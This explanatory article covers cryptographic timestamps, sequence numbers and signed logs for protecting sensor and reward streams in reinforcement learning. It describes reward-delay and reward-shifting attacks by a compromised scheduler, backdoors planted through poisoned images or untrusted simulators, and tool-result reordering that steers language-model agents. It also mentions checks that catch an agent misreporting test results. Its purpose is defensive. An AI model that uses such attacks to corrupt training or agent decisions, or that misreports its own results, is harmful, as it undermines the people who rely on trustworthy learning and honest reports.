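# Secure timestamps, sequence numbers and signed logs for sensor and reward data in machine learning

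## What does a learner need to trust about its inputs?

Secure timestamps, sequence numbers and signed logs show when a piece of data existed, its place in a series and where it came from. Network engineers have long used them to protect messages. In machine learning, they protect streams of sensor readings and rewards. A program that learns from these streams can go wrong even when every value it receives is correct, because values may arrive late, out of order or not at all.

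The danger is easiest to see in reinforcement learning, where a program called the learner picks an action, receives a reward (a number that scores the result), and adjusts itself to collect more reward over time. This is usually described mathematically as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. Training produces a policy, a rule that picks an action for each state.

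Experience comes in units of four parts: state, action, reward, next state. Many algorithms keep an estimate Q(state, action) of the total discounted reward to expect after taking that action in that state. Each unit, or tuple, yields a target for the estimate:

target = reward + γ × Q(next state, next action)

The learner then changes its weights, the adjustable numbers inside its neural network, to bring Q(state, action) closer to the target. The formula contains no check that the four parts belong together. Sarkar, Feng and colleagues studied attackers who delay rewards without altering them, and wrote in *Reward Delay Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that most reinforcement learning algorithms "implicitly assume strong synchrony".

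### A car that learns to keep its lane

For example, a model car is learning to steer around an indoor track. On a track without obstacles, the best path usually follows the centre of the right lane, according to the survey *Autonomous Driving Small-Scale Cars* (2024), and the car has to keep correcting its steering by its position relative to the lane. The car's camera takes a picture every 50 milliseconds. At the same rate, a position sensor with its own clock measures the car's distance from the lane centre in centimetres. A separate reward program turns each position reading into a reward of 1 at the centre, minus 0.1 for every centimetre to either side. The learner receives the pictures and rewards and outputs steering angles.

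Full-sized cars have learned the same task. In *Learning to Drive in a Day*, Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018) trained a two-seat electric Renault on a 250-metre stretch of road. The inputs were images from one forward-facing camera and the measured speed and steering angle, and all computation ran on board. They rewarded forward speed and ended each attempt when the safety driver took over, so their reward, unlike those in many other designs, did not depend on a lane-position sensor. Sarkar and colleagues describe one of those other designs, in which software infers a lane-following reward from camera, satellite positioning and motion-sensor data. Such a reward is itself a processed sensor reading and takes time to compute.

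A misplaced reward can reverse the direction of an update. Suppose the model car has drifted 9 centimetres to the right, steers left, and half a second later is 2 centimetres from the centre. The reward for the latest steering command is 0.8. If γ is 0.9, the value Kendall and colleagues used, and the learner's estimates for the present and the next step are both 5.0, the target is 0.8 + 0.9 × 5.0 = 5.3, so the update raises the value of the steering command. If the learner instead uses the reward from half a second earlier, 0.1, the target is 4.6, and the update lowers the value of a good command even though both rewards are genuine outputs of the reward program.

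### From the lens to the weights

The camera takes picture number 412 when light falls on its image chip, and that moment is the picture's capture time. An attacker who changes the scene, for example by sticking white tape across the track, acts before there is any data to protect.

The camera's processor turns the picture into a record, which is one unit of input together with its identifying fields, such as the stream name, sequence number 412 and a timestamp. The timestamp can be false. In a protected system, the processor also adds a cryptographic tag, which makes the camera the signer of the record. An attacker who takes over the signer or steals its key can produce false records with valid tags.

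The record then crosses the car's network. *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations* (Rescorla and Korver, 2003) describes the threat model that designers of internet protocols commonly use, in which the attacker can read every packet and can remove, change or inject packets undetected. It also distinguishes attackers on the path from attackers off it. A laptop that has merely joined the car's wireless network can send forged position readings, but it cannot necessarily intercept real ones. A compromised router between the camera and the computer can hold back or drop picture 412.

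Once the record is on the onboard computer, a scheduler decides which program runs next, and so whether the reward program processes a position reading now or a few steps later. Sarkar and colleagues place their attacker in this scheduler. Their example is ROS 2, a software kit for robots whose modular design lets users replace the component that orders the tasks. Someone who gets into the software can replace it too, and the change can go unnoticed for a long time as long as the replacement does nothing openly malicious. Their attacker can read the learner's memory through side channels (indirect traces such as cache behaviour) but cannot write to it. An attacker could also take over the reward program, which would be worse for the defender because the attacker could then choose the rewards directly.

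The learner next writes the finished tuple to the replay buffer, and later draws batches of old tuples from it to compute weight updates. Kendall and colleagues drew a tuple more often when the learner's error on it was larger. Picture 412 may therefore influence the weights several times, even minutes after its capture, and an intruder with access to the buffer could reach it throughout that time. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) assumes roughly this kind of attacker, against a mobile robot with a camera and a laser distance sensor. The attacker can alter a small share of the training images but not the rewards or the laser readings, and wants a policy that behaves normally until a chosen visual trigger appears.

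An attack can also come from the simulator used for training. Developers often train a machine in a simulator before running it on a track, and someone else may have written the simulator or may run it. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (2026) presents an attack called Daze, in which a malicious simulator implants a hidden behaviour without altering or observing any rewards. Having the simulator's operator sign each record would not prevent this, since the operator is the attacker.

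The standard network model covers only part of this route. Rescorla and Korver assume that the machines at both ends have not been compromised, and call protection "extraordinarily difficult" when one of them has. The car's scheduler, reward program and store are all part of an end machine. A tag protects a record only between the signer and the program that verifies it, so where the check happens matters as much as how strong the tag is. If the onboard computer checks picture 412 on arrival and then discards the tag, the picture is no longer protected in the scheduler or the store.

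### Five separate properties

"Can the learner trust this record?" is too coarse a question, because a record can pass on one count and fail on another.

| Property | What it means | How the car could lose it |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | The record comes unaltered from the source it names | A laptop on the network sends readings in the position sensor's name |
| Order | Records enter learning in the sequence in which the source made them | Picture 413 takes the place of picture 412 |
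| Completeness | No record is missing | Every picture of a wheel on the lane marking disappears |
| Freshness | The record is recent and not a replay | A router plays back yesterday's straight stretch as the car enters a bend |
| Truth of content | The values describe the world correctly | White tape on the floor passes for a lane marking, and the camera signs the picture |

Internet engineers made most of these distinctions long before anyone applied them to learning. Shirey (2007), in *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2*, separates the integrity of a single packet from the integrity of a stream, which also needs protection against insertion, reordering, deletion and delay. If each picture carries only its own valid tag, the car has only single-packet integrity. Shirey also separates authenticity from freshness, noting that data with proof of origin "may have originated at any time in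 the past".

Truth of content is the property least like the others. Shirey defines data integrity as constancy of the values and expressly excludes both the information they represent and the trustworthiness of their source. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance that the US National Security Agency wrote with partner agencies in four countries, recommends hashes, digital signatures and an append-only signed ledger for training data. It also quotes a warning that signed metadata about a picture's origin does not by itself establish whether the picture is "true". A second sensor or a human inspector may detect the tape on the floor, which signing cannot do.

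The properties in the table apply to one stream at a time, but a tuple combines pictures, steering commands and rewards from separate streams. Each stream can arrive complete and in order even if the rewards run ten steps behind the pictures. The learner therefore also needs exact binding, which ties each reward to the one state and action it belongs to.

### The tools

A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, the hash. The same picture always gives the same hash, and a picture with one altered pixel gives, for all practical purposes, a different one. For security, nobody should also be able to recover the data from its hash or find two inputs with the same hash. According to Shirey, for a hash of n bits, finding a second input with the same hash as a given one takes about 2ⁿ attempts, and finding any two inputs with the same hash takes about 2ⁿᐟ², which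 is still 2¹²⁸ for a 256-bit hash.

A hash alone does not show who made a picture, since an attacker who changes the picture can compute a new hash for it. A message authentication code (MAC) solves this with a secret key that the camera and computer share. The common construction, HMAC, makes a tag by hashing the data with the key and then hashing the result with the key again. Only someone with the key can make a valid tag. But the computer also has the key, so a MAC cannot show an outsider which of the two made the record, and a thief who copies the key from the computer can forge pictures that appear to come from the camera.

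With a digital signature, the camera signs each picture with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, which cannot be used to sign. Balan, Learney and Wood (2025), in *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*, state the usual security goal, that an attacker who has many signed messages still cannot feasibly produce a valid signature on a new one. Makers can lock the private key in tamper-resistant hardware inside the camera, which strengthens the link between a picture and one device. Balan and colleagues also note that cropping or resizing a picture breaks the match with the camera's signature, and learners routinely shrink pictures before using them.

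A sequence number rises by one with each record in a stream, so if 413 follows 411, record 412 is missing or late. The tag must cover the sequence number, or an attacker can renumber the records. A nonce, a number used only once, helps detect old recordings. At the start of a drive, the computer sends the camera a fresh random number, and the camera includes it in the data it signs. Yesterday's recording contains yesterday's nonce, so it fails the check. Passing the check shows that a record is newer than the nonce, but establishing the time of day requires a trustworthy clock or an outside timestamping service.

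A hash chain is a log in which each record contains the hash of the record before it. For example, a toy hash could multiply the previous hash by 7, add the reading, and keep the last two digits. Suppose the chain starts from 16 and the position sensor reports 3, 5 and 4 centimetres.

| Record | Previous hash | Reading | Hash of this record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 3 | 15 |
| 2 | 15 | 5 | 10 |
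| 3 | 10 | 4 | 74 |

Someone now changes the second reading from 5 to 9. The hash of record 2 becomes 14, but record 3 still contains 10, and the chain breaks at that link. A more careful attacker also rewrites record 3 to contain 14. The links then fit again, and the final hash changes from 74 to 02. Only a person who kept the 74 somewhere out of the attacker's reach, or who holds the signer's signature on it, can tell. (The toy rule is trivially easy to cheat, which is why real chains use a cryptographic hash.)

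A Merkle root does a similar job for a whole set of records. A program hashes every record, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash, the root, remains. Berghoff (2020), in *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks*, uses such a tree with a signed root to fix which data went into a training run. To prove that one record belongs to the set, the prover supplies the neighbouring hash at each level, and the verifier recomputes the path to the root. An hour of driving gives 72,000 pictures, and the proof for any one of them needs at most 17 neighbouring hashes. Berghoff notes that the method shows that training used the stated data, but not whether someone had manipulated them beforehand. Berghoff also suggests extending the protection back to sensor data in transit, which could keep out poisoned samples that an attacker adds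 after signing but would not help with the tape on the floor.

### Detecting a loss and making it good

Secure timestamps, sequence numbers and signed logs don't prevent an attacker from changing the data. According to Shirey, an integrity service can only detect a change and report it, and which changes it detects depends on the mechanism. For example, a single parity bit, which records whether the number of ones in a message is odd or even, detects one flipped bit but not two.

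The jump in sequence numbers from 411 to 413 reveals that picture 412 is missing, but no key or hash can rebuild it. Recovering it takes ordinary engineering, such as a copy in the camera's memory, a request to resend, or a second cable. A resent picture that arrives 200 milliseconds late is useless for steering, because the car has moved on by four frames, but it can still complete its tuple in the store and be used for learning. An attacker who also blocks the resend has achieved a denial of service, which Rescorla and Korver describe as often easy to mount and difficult to stop.

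How the learner responds to an alarm is a design decision outside cryptography. Kendall and colleagues built their replay buffer to tolerate missing or faulty episodes, and gave the safety driver an "undo" command that restored the model to its state before the episode. They used the command for harmless interruptions, such as another driver needing the road, but it would also work after a failed signature check. Silently discarding incomplete tuples is simpler but riskier, because an attacker could drop images only when the car nears the edge of the lane. The learner would then never train on those situations, even though every tuple left in the buffer is genuine.

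## What do delayed or shuffled rewards do to a learner?

In the simplest case, a learning problem has one state and two actions. Action A always gives a reward of 1, and action B always gives 0. Because there is only one state, the learner can ignore the future and average the rewards it receives after each action. If rewards arrive promptly, the averages are 1 for A and 0 for B.

Suppose instead that every reward arrives one step late, and the learner credits it to the action it has just taken. A learner that alternates between A and B records this:

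| Step | Action | Reward earned | Reward credited to this action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1 | none yet |
| 2 | B | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | A | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | B | 0 | 1 |

The averages are reversed, with A at 0 and B at 1. If training stopped there, the policy would always choose B. A learner that acts at random does a little better. The reward it credits to an action is unrelated to that action, so both averages settle at 0.5 and it learns nothing.

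The damage depends on how often the learner repeats itself. If it repeats its last action with probability p, and rewards arrive d steps late, then in the long run

average for A − average for B = (2p − 1)ᵈ

The correct difference is 1. A learner that alternates between actions (p = 0) gets −1 with a delay of one step, but gets the correct value with a delay of two. A learner that acts at random (p = 0.5) gets 0. One that repeats its last action nine times out of ten (p = 0.9) gets 0.8 with a delay of one step, 0.17 with eight steps and 0.03 with sixteen. In all these cases, every reward is genuine and arrives in order.

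Playing the same action many times in a row protects a learner when rewards are delayed. *Bandits with Delayed, Aggregated Anonymous Feedback* (Pike-Burke, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) builds an algorithm on this idea for bandits, which are learning problems with one state and several actions. In its version, each reward arrives after a random delay, and the learner sees only the sum of the rewards that arrive in a round, not which actions earned them. The algorithm repeats each action long enough that most of the reward arriving belongs to that action. It then discards the actions that have clearly performed worse and ignores all rewards that arrive during a buffer period before the next phase.

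The usual measure of success is regret, the reward lost compared with always playing the best action. With K actions, T rounds and delays below a known limit, the regret of this algorithm grows at most in proportion to √(KT log K) + K × (average delay). That matches the best earlier guarantee for late rewards that carry labels, so losing the labels barely worsens the guarantee. *Reinforcement Learning with Delayed, Composite, and Partially Anonymous Reward* (2023) addresses a related problem in environments with many states.

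These guarantees don't hold against an attacker, however. Pike-Burke and colleagues assume that the learner knows the average delay and that delays are random and don't depend on which action earned the reward. An attacker could hold back only the rewards for good actions. The learner must also be free to choose its actions. Pike-Burke and colleagues call assigning credit "hopeless in a passive learning setting" unless the learner has more information about how the data arose.

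### An attacker who controls the schedule

Sarkar and colleagues tested how much harm an attacker could do by delaying rewards. Their attacker controls the scheduler but cannot alter the rewards. The learner is a deep Q-network, a neural network that takes the screen of a video game as input and estimates Q for each possible move. Its target uses the highest Q in the next state.

The attacker keeps a buffer of recent rewards. At each step, the attacker adds the newest reward to the buffer and picks one to release. The learner stores the released reward with the current state, action and next state. To keep the attack from being too obvious, the attacker discards any reward more than eight steps late. In the model car, eight steps would be 0.4 seconds.

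An attacker may want the learner to end up with a policy that collects as little reward as possible, which is called an untargeted attack. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants the learner to prefer a particular action in particular states and doesn't care what it does elsewhere.

Choosing which reward to release is itself a reinforcement learning problem. The attacker's state consists of the learner's current Q function, its latest tuple and the contents of the buffer, and the attacker's actions are the rewards available for release. Sarkar and colleagues therefore trained a second Q-network to run the attack. The difficulty is that the attacker learns whether the attack worked only when training ends, which is far too late to guide individual choices. They replaced this final result with a score that the attacker can compute at every step. For untargeted attacks, the score is

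attacker's score = − Σ P(action) × Q(action)

where the sum runs over all the actions. Q is the learner's estimate before the update, and P is the probability of each action if the learner chose in proportion to the exponential of its estimates after the update. Suppose the learner values two actions at 2 and 0. A reward that leaves these estimates alone gives probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, and a score of −1.76. A reward that pulls the two estimates level gives probabilities of 0.5 each and a score of −1, so the attacker prefers it. The attacker has to approximate the update, because the learner actually draws random batches from its replay buffer.

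For targeted attacks, the score is positive if the predicted update moves the learner's policy towards the attacker's target policy and negative if it moves the policy away. Sarkar and colleagues also tried a simple rule that uses no second network. In a target state, the attacker releases the highest reward in the buffer if the learner currently favours the wanted action, and the lowest if it doesn't. In all other states, the attacker releases a random reward from the buffer.

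### Pong and Breakout

Sarkar and colleagues used two Atari games, Pong and Breakout, and tested the learner on separate episodes after each training episode. Under the untargeted attack, its score stayed near −21 in Pong, which means it lost practically every point, and near 0 in Breakout. Without an attack, the same learner trained well on both games.

An attacker who only wants to ruin training doesn't need the second network. Releasing a random reward from the buffer did about as much harm, and so did delaying every reward by exactly eight steps. Neither method requires reading the learner's memory or training anything, and a faulty scheduler might do the same damage by accident.

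Doubling the maximum delay to sixteen steps barely strengthened the attack. In the two-action example, a delay of eight steps already removes most of the difference between a good action and a bad one, so a longer delay has little left to remove. Something similar may have happened in the games, although they are far more complicated.

Starting with a good policy does not protect a learner that keeps training. When Sarkar and colleagues took a network that already played well and trained it further on delayed rewards, its score decayed exponentially. Crude delays again worked as well as the learned attack. An attacker who gains access only after deployment can therefore still undo what a machine has learned, if the machine is still learning.

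Targeted attacks require more skill. The attacker wanted the learner to choose "do not move" in states where a well-trained network would have done something else. Success was the share of visits to these states in which the learner stayed still. The learned attack clearly beat random and fixed delays, and it improved as training went on, while their success stayed flat or fell. The simple rule also worked well. A longer maximum delay made no difference to the success rate.

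### Rewards in order but out of place

Sarkar and colleagues then assumed a basic defence, in which secure timestamps let the learner detect any reward used out of sequence. The attacker can no longer swap rewards but can still delay or drop them, which the paper calls a reward shifting attack. The attacker waits until the buffer holds eight rewards, drops at most a few of the oldest, and releases the rest in order. The learner then matches the released rewards, one by one, with its states and actions.

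Suppose the attacker drops rewards 1 and 2. The learner's first tuples then look like this:

| State and action from step | Reward used | Later than the previous reward? | Earned at this step? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | no previous reward | no |
| 2 | 4 | yes | no |
| 3 | 5 | yes | no |

Every row passes the check, although every tuple is wrong. In Pong the learner still ended near −20, barely better than with no defence, and in Breakout it stayed far below its normal score. Dropping rewards at random was again enough to ruin the performance of a network that already played well. This time the learned attack was visibly more effective than random dropping, and the gap grew with training. In targeted attacks it also succeeded more often than random shifting.

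The defence fails because it compares each reward only with the previous reward, not with the state and action paired with it. The late rewards in the two-action example would also pass this check, without the attacker dropping anything. A receiver could use the same timestamps to look for gaps in the series or to require exact binding. The experiment is therefore evidence against checking order alone, and it leaves open how well secure timestamps would work in a stricter check.

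It also rests on only two games and one family of learning algorithms. The timestamps existed only as a rule that limited the attacker's moves, and nobody built a timestamping system or attacked a real scheduler. Sarkar and colleagues suggest further work on hardware that keeps states and rewards synchronised, and on learning algorithms that depend less on synchrony.

### Other algorithms and other tasks

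The paper made attacks on reward timing a research question, but they remain a small part of the field. Most attacks in the survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) target the learner's observations, environment or training data, and relatively few target its rewards or actions. Most of the evidence on other algorithms comes from studies of delays that no attacker caused.

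*An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues, 2020) tested constant delays on two algorithms, D4PG and DMPO. The learners had to swing up a pole on a cart and make three simulated bodies walk: one with two legs, one with four, and a humanoid. Each algorithm trained for 30,000 episodes on each task, with five random seeds. Performance dropped significantly only when rewards were about 100 steps late, except on the humanoid, where it degraded quickly. Late observations and late actions did harm at much shorter delays. The paper suggests that a learner can still credit a late reward to the action that led to it, but that this is harder in complicated tasks like the humanoid's.

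This seems to conflict with the Pong result, where a constant delay of eight steps was ruinous. The two studies used different algorithms and tasks, so comparing them cannot show which difference was responsible. The kind of reward probably matters. A walking robot that earns reward for its posture and speed earns nearly the same amount from one step to the next, so a reward from eight steps ago is often close to the right one. In Pong the reward is zero until someone scores. The model car is probably somewhere in between, since its distance from the lane centre changes gradually on a straight and quickly in a bend. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues kept the delay constant within each run, but an attacker has no reason to do so.

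The choice of algorithm matters when observations are late. In the experiments in *Can Hindsight Critics Guide Delayed Actors?* (2026), PPO, a widely used algorithm that changes its policy in small steps, was robust across a wide range of observation delays. SAC and TD3 did moderately well, and A2C did consistently poorly. This ranking may not hold for late rewards, because a late observation affects what the learner does next, while a late reward affects what it learns about an action it has already taken. Sarkar and colleagues expected their attacks to carry over easily to other deep Q-learning algorithms, but they didn't make that claim about PPO.

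### Waiting for the right reward

If the learner is given the length of the reward delay, the remedy is simple. Sintes, Bušić and Zhu (2026), in *Structural Equivalence and Learning Dynamics in Delayed Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested it on a grid where two learners must pass through a single gap in a wall and reach their targets at the same time. The reward is −1 for each step and 10 for success. Each learner keeps a table of Q values and receives both observations and rewards k steps late, where k is fixed.

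The learners performed much worse when they paired each late reward with whatever state and action were current. One reason was that each episode ended before its last k rewards arrived, so the learners never received the reward of 10 for succeeding. Delivering those last rewards at the end of the episode fixed this, but the learners still paired rewards with the wrong states and actions. Sintes and colleagues then had the learners hold each state and action in a buffer for k steps, until the matching reward arrived. With both changes, they learned as well as learners with undelayed rewards. The memory the buffer needs grows in proportion to k.

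The remedy introduces an error in algorithms such as SARSA, whose target uses the next action the learner took. By the time the reward arrives, the policy that chose that action is k steps out of date. Sintes and colleagues consider the error negligible for small tables but expect it to become serious for neural networks.

Counting k steps works only while k stays constant. If an attacker changes the delay or drops a reward, the learner assigns every later reward to the wrong action until something restores the match. A reward labelled with its state and action doesn't need counting. Theory also suggests that a learner with labelled feedback can tolerate hostile delays to some extent. *Delay-Adapted Policy Optimization and Improved Regret for Adversarial MDP* (2023) considers an adversary who chooses in advance how many episodes late each episode's feedback will be, without telling the learner.

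Developers of language models face a similar problem even without an attacker. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model on ratings of its answers, and some of those ratings come from slow sources. *Retroactive Advantage Correction* (Raj, 2026) lists programs that run and check code, groups of large models that act as judges, and people who review difficult cases. Their ratings may arrive several updates after the answer. Standard PPO uses a fast, rough score instead and discards the slow rating when it arrives.

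Raj measured the effect on a toy problem with three states and two actions, using the distance between the learned policy and the best one. The distance was 0.082 with one slow source and 0.244 with five. The proposed correction keeps a queue of answers that have no verdict yet. When a verdict arrives, the program adds the difference between the slow and fast scores to the next update, weighted by how likely the current policy still is to give that answer. With two slow sources, this reduced the distance from 0.143 to 0.003. In a second comparison, with an average delay of 25 updates, waiting for every verdict also worked well but took 26 times as long. Raj has checked the algebra on real scores from language models, but has not yet trained a large model this way.

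The queue works only if the program knows which answer each late verdict refers to, which again requires a trustworthy label. If verdicts regularly arrive late, a compromised scheduler that delays a few more of them is also harder to notice.

### Late results and language-model agents

Timing can also influence a model that isn't learning. A language-model agent is a program in which a language model calls tools, such as a search engine or a database, and acts on what they return. When it calls several tools at once, the surrounding software may pass on each result as soon as it is ready. *ChronosAttack* (Moafi and Vashagh, 2026) studies an attacker who slows some of the tools to control the order in which the model reads the results. The attacker cannot alter, add or remove any result, so a hash of each one would still match.

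In one task, the model chooses among three tree-planting programmes using four reports, about equity, heat, tree survival and cost. The equity report favours one of the programmes. Qwen3, a model from Alibaba, never chose that programme when it read the equity report first, but chose it in all 30 trials when it read the report last, despite instructions that the order of arrival did not matter.

Other models reacted less predictably. In a task about cloud backups, an order meant to steer Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash towards one option cut how often it chose that option from 100% to 7%. The order that worked on Qwen3 had no effect on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. However, trying all 24 possible orders and keeping the best raised how often Terra chose the programme the attacker wanted from 0% to 60% in fresh trials. The delays required were short, at most 151 milliseconds in the tasks with four tools,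 but Moafi and Vashagh replayed the different orders to the models without slowing down any live tools. The tasks also had no correct answers, so the results show how far an attacker can move a decision but not how often the decision becomes wrong.

Waiting for all the results and sorting them into a fixed order, which sequence numbers would make easy, stops the attacker from choosing the order. But the model then reads them all at once instead of one at a time, and this alone changed some decisions. Gemini chose the attacker's option in 60% of trials with this defence, compared with 37% when results arrived naturally. Showing the results in a random order, or taking a vote over many orders, also pushed at least one model towards the attacker's option.

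The most reliable defence was to have the model summarise each result without seeing the others, then decide from the summaries in a fixed order. Against the patient attacker, this kept every model except Terra at or below its natural rate. Terra's rate was 3% instead of 0%. The defence needed five or six model calls per decision, about as many as the unprotected agent, while the vote needed 24. It also changed some of Gemini's choices when nobody was attacking.

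## How can a receiver check where a record came from and where it belongs?

A learner can use a late reward correctly if it can match the reward to the right state and action. The signer therefore has to identify that state and action in the record, and the tag has to cover those identifiers.

### What goes into a record

The model car's camera record for picture 412 could contain the nine fields below. The car is on its seventh run, or the seventh time someone has switched it on. It is in that run's third episode, or attempt at the track, which began with picture 401.

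| Field | Picture 412 | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Run | 7 | Yesterday's pictures pass as today's |
| Stream | Camera | A recording from one source passes as another's |
| Episode | 3 | A reward from step 12 of an earlier attempt fits step 12 of this one |
| Step | 12 | The receiver has to match rewards to actions by counting |
| Sequence number | 412 | Missing, repeated and swapped pictures go unnoticed |
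| Capture time | 14:03:20.60 | An old picture looks new |
| Hash of the payload | Hash of the image | An attacker can put a different image under the same label |
| Hash of the previous record | Hash of record 411 | An attacker can join pieces of two genuine logs |
| Tag | Covers all the fields above | Anyone can write a record |

A reward's record has the same fields, with the reward as its payload. The last picture of an episode is not followed by an action and has no reward, so after two finished episodes the rewards' sequence numbers are two behind the pictures'. The reward for step 12 is therefore number 410, while the picture for that step is number 412. A receiver that matched pictures to rewards by sequence number would pair that picture with the reward for step 14.

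Each stream needs its own counter and key. IPsec, a family of standards that protects internet traffic, has one counter per protected connection. According to *IP Encapsulating Security Payload (ESP)* (Kent, 2005), receivers cannot use the counter to reject replays if several senders share a connection, because the protocol has no way to synchronize the senders' counters.

A counter value must also never repeat under the same key. IPsec's basic 32-bit counter would last the camera 6.8 years at 20 pictures a second. But if the car resets its counters every morning and keeps its keys, yesterday's picture 412 has a valid tag and the same number as today's. The receiver can tell the two pictures apart by the run field, which could hold the nonce from the start of the drive.

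Drones already use a smaller format of this kind. MAVLink is a protocol that connects autopilots with ground stations. In its documentation, *Message Signing (Authentication)* describes 13 extra bytes per message: one for the link, six for a timestamp and six for a tag. The timestamp must rise with every message in a stream, so it shows both order and age. It can rise by more than one, so a jump does not reveal a missing message. The 13 bytes also contain nothing that links one message to another, which a learner would need for its rewards.

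The signer has to convert the fields to bytes in exactly one way before making the tag. If it just joined the digits, step 1 with sequence number 23 and step 12 with sequence number 3 would both become 123 and share a tag. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (Fernandez, 2026) uses a standard encoding that sorts field names and allows only one way to write each number. Its system signs human decisions about halted AI agents, but sensor records need equally careful encoding.

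Some designs merge the previous hash with the tag. Wu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Does Not Compose*, protect the memory of a language-model agent like this:

tag of entry n = HMAC(key; n, entry n, tag of entry n − 1)

This saves a field, but only someone with the key can check the links. With a separate hash chain, anyone can.

### Six checks

A valid tag does not show that a record belongs where the receiver is about to put it. *MMLA* (2026), a design for a learning system with a protected memory, originally included a theorem that changing any entry would require forging a tag or finding two inputs with the same hash. According to a correction, an attacker can put back a whole old entry, whose tag is still valid. The receiver therefore has to compare each record with what it expects at that moment.

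For each stream, the receiver remembers the run, the next sequence number and the hash of the last record it accepted. It then checks every new record in this order:

1. The tag fits the record and the stream's key. A failure exposes forgery.
2. The run and stream are the expected ones. A failure exposes a replay from another run or stream.
3. The sequence number is the next one. A failure exposes reordering, a repeat or a gap.
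4. The previous hash matches the last accepted record. A failure exposes splicing, in which an attacker joins pieces of two genuine logs.
5. The episode and step match the tuple that the record is about to enter. For a reward, the hashes of the picture and the steering command must match too. A failure exposes mispairing.
6. The record's age, counted from its capture time, is below a deadline. A failure exposes late delivery.

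Check 4 covers a case that check 3 misses. If the camera crashes in the middle of a run and restarts with an old copy of its counter, it makes a second picture 412 with a valid tag. An attacker could then mix pictures from before and after the crash. The previous hash shows which picture 412 each picture 413 follows.

The receiver must not update its count before the tag has passed the integrity check, although Kent allows a quick look at the sequence number first to save work on obvious duplicates. If the receiver updated the count earlier, an attacker could send one forged packet with an enormous number and make it reject every genuine packet that followed. Once a record has passed checks 1 to 4, the count should move on even if the record then fails check 5 or 6. Otherwise, one late picture would block all the pictures behind it.

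Exceptions to check 1 weaken all the later checks. MAVLink lets developers accept some messages without a tag, such as status reports from radios. According to PX4's *MAVLink Message Signing*, a separate function in the PX4 autopilot determines what happens to each message with a missing or wrong tag.

The deadline in check 6 depends on what the learner does with the record. MAVLink discards messages more than a minute behind the local clock. In the model car, a minute is 1,200 steps, while delays of eight steps were enough to ruin learning in Pong. A deadline that suits a drone operator can therefore be too long to protect a learner that matches rewards by order of arrival.

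### Six records from the track

Suppose the receiver has accepted pictures up to 412 and rewards up to 408, which belonged to step 10. An attacker in the router now swaps two pictures, replays one from yesterday and holds back a reward. These six records arrive:

| Arrival | Record | Run | Step | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reward 409 | 7 | 11 | Passes |
| 2 | Picture 414 | 7 | 14 | Fails check 3, because 413 is next |
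| 3 | Picture 413 | 7 | 13 | Passes |
| 4 | Picture 415 | 6 | 15 | Fails check 2 |
| 5 | Reward 410 | 7 | 12 | Passes checks 1 to 4, fails check 5 |
| 6 | Picture 415 | 7 | 15 | Passes |

If the receiver kept picture 414 instead of deleting it, it can accept the picture as soon as 413 has arrived, so the swap causes only a short delay.

The replayed picture has a valid tag, and the attacker chose it because its number is the one the receiver expects next. The receiver can detect the replay by checking the run field. Without that field, check 4 would still catch it, because yesterday's picture 415 contains the hash of yesterday's 414.

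Reward 410 is genuine and next in its stream, so it would also pass the order check that Sarkar and colleagues tested. But by the time it arrives, the learner has pictures 413 and 414 and is completing the tuple for step 13. A learner that matched rewards by arrival would add it to that tuple. The label lets the learner assign it to step 12, where it belongs.

### From shifting to withholding

The receiver enforces exact binding with check 5. Suppose that an attacker controls only the timing and cannot forge tags or find two inputs with the same hash. Suppose also that the reward program correctly labels one reward for each step, and that the learner completes a tuple only with a reward whose labels match. Then only one reward fits the tuple for step 12. The attacker can deliver or withhold that reward but cannot substitute another. Every completed tuple therefore contains its own reward,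 and an attacker who tries to shift rewards can only withhold them.

In the earlier example, the attacker dropped rewards 1 and 2. With exact binding, steps 1 and 2 would have no reward, and steps 3, 4 and 5 would have the right ones. This is a deduction from the assumptions above, not an experimental result.

An attacker who withholds records can still do harm by choosing which steps the learner never learns from. A short deadline makes this easier. MITRE's *Network Timestamps*, which describes a defence for embedded devices, warns that a device that rejects old messages may also reject valid ones that an adversary has delayed. A learner with a replay buffer can accept a much longer deadline for rewards than for the images it uses to steer.

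### A true timestamp on an old reward

Exact binding works only if the reward program puts the right label on each reward, and a compromised scheduler can interfere before that happens. The scheduler that Sarkar and colleagues describe can delay both the task that computes a reward and the finished reward.

Suppose the position sensor measures the car 9 centimetres from the centre at 14:03:20.00. The scheduler delays the reward program until 14:03:20.50, when the car is 2 centimetres from the centre. The program takes the old reading from its queue and computes a reward of 0.1, when the correct reward is now 0.8. It signs the 0.1 with the current step and the current time, which is accurate for the computation but half a second after the measurement. If the receiver treats that time as the capture time, the record passes all six checks.

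A reward record should contain the hashes and capture times of its inputs. If the clocks agree, the receiver can then see, for example, that a position reading is half a second older than the steering command it is supposed to help evaluate. *Preregistered Belief Revision Contracts* (2026) similarly recommends that each piece of evidence AI agents use to revise their beliefs be tied to the inputs that produced it and include the version of the program that evaluated it.

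If the receiver has the signed inputs, it can also recompute the reward, so it no longer has to trust the reward program to compute it correctly. For the car, this takes one line of arithmetic. *Signed RL Environments* (Ghosh, 2026) builds training tasks for language-model agents this way. A program that the agent cannot reach signs each command before the command runs, then adds the output and a hash of every file in the agent's workspace to the record. At the end of the episode, a verifier with no network access computes the reward from the signed record alone, so anyone with a copy can repeat the calculation. If the record has a gap, the reward is 0.

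The file hashes also guard against old inputs. In one of Ghosh's tasks, the agent writes code and reports whether the tests passed. The verifier compares this report with the last test run on the final version of the code. A genuine result from before the final edit does not count, just as a half-second-old position reading should not count for the car.

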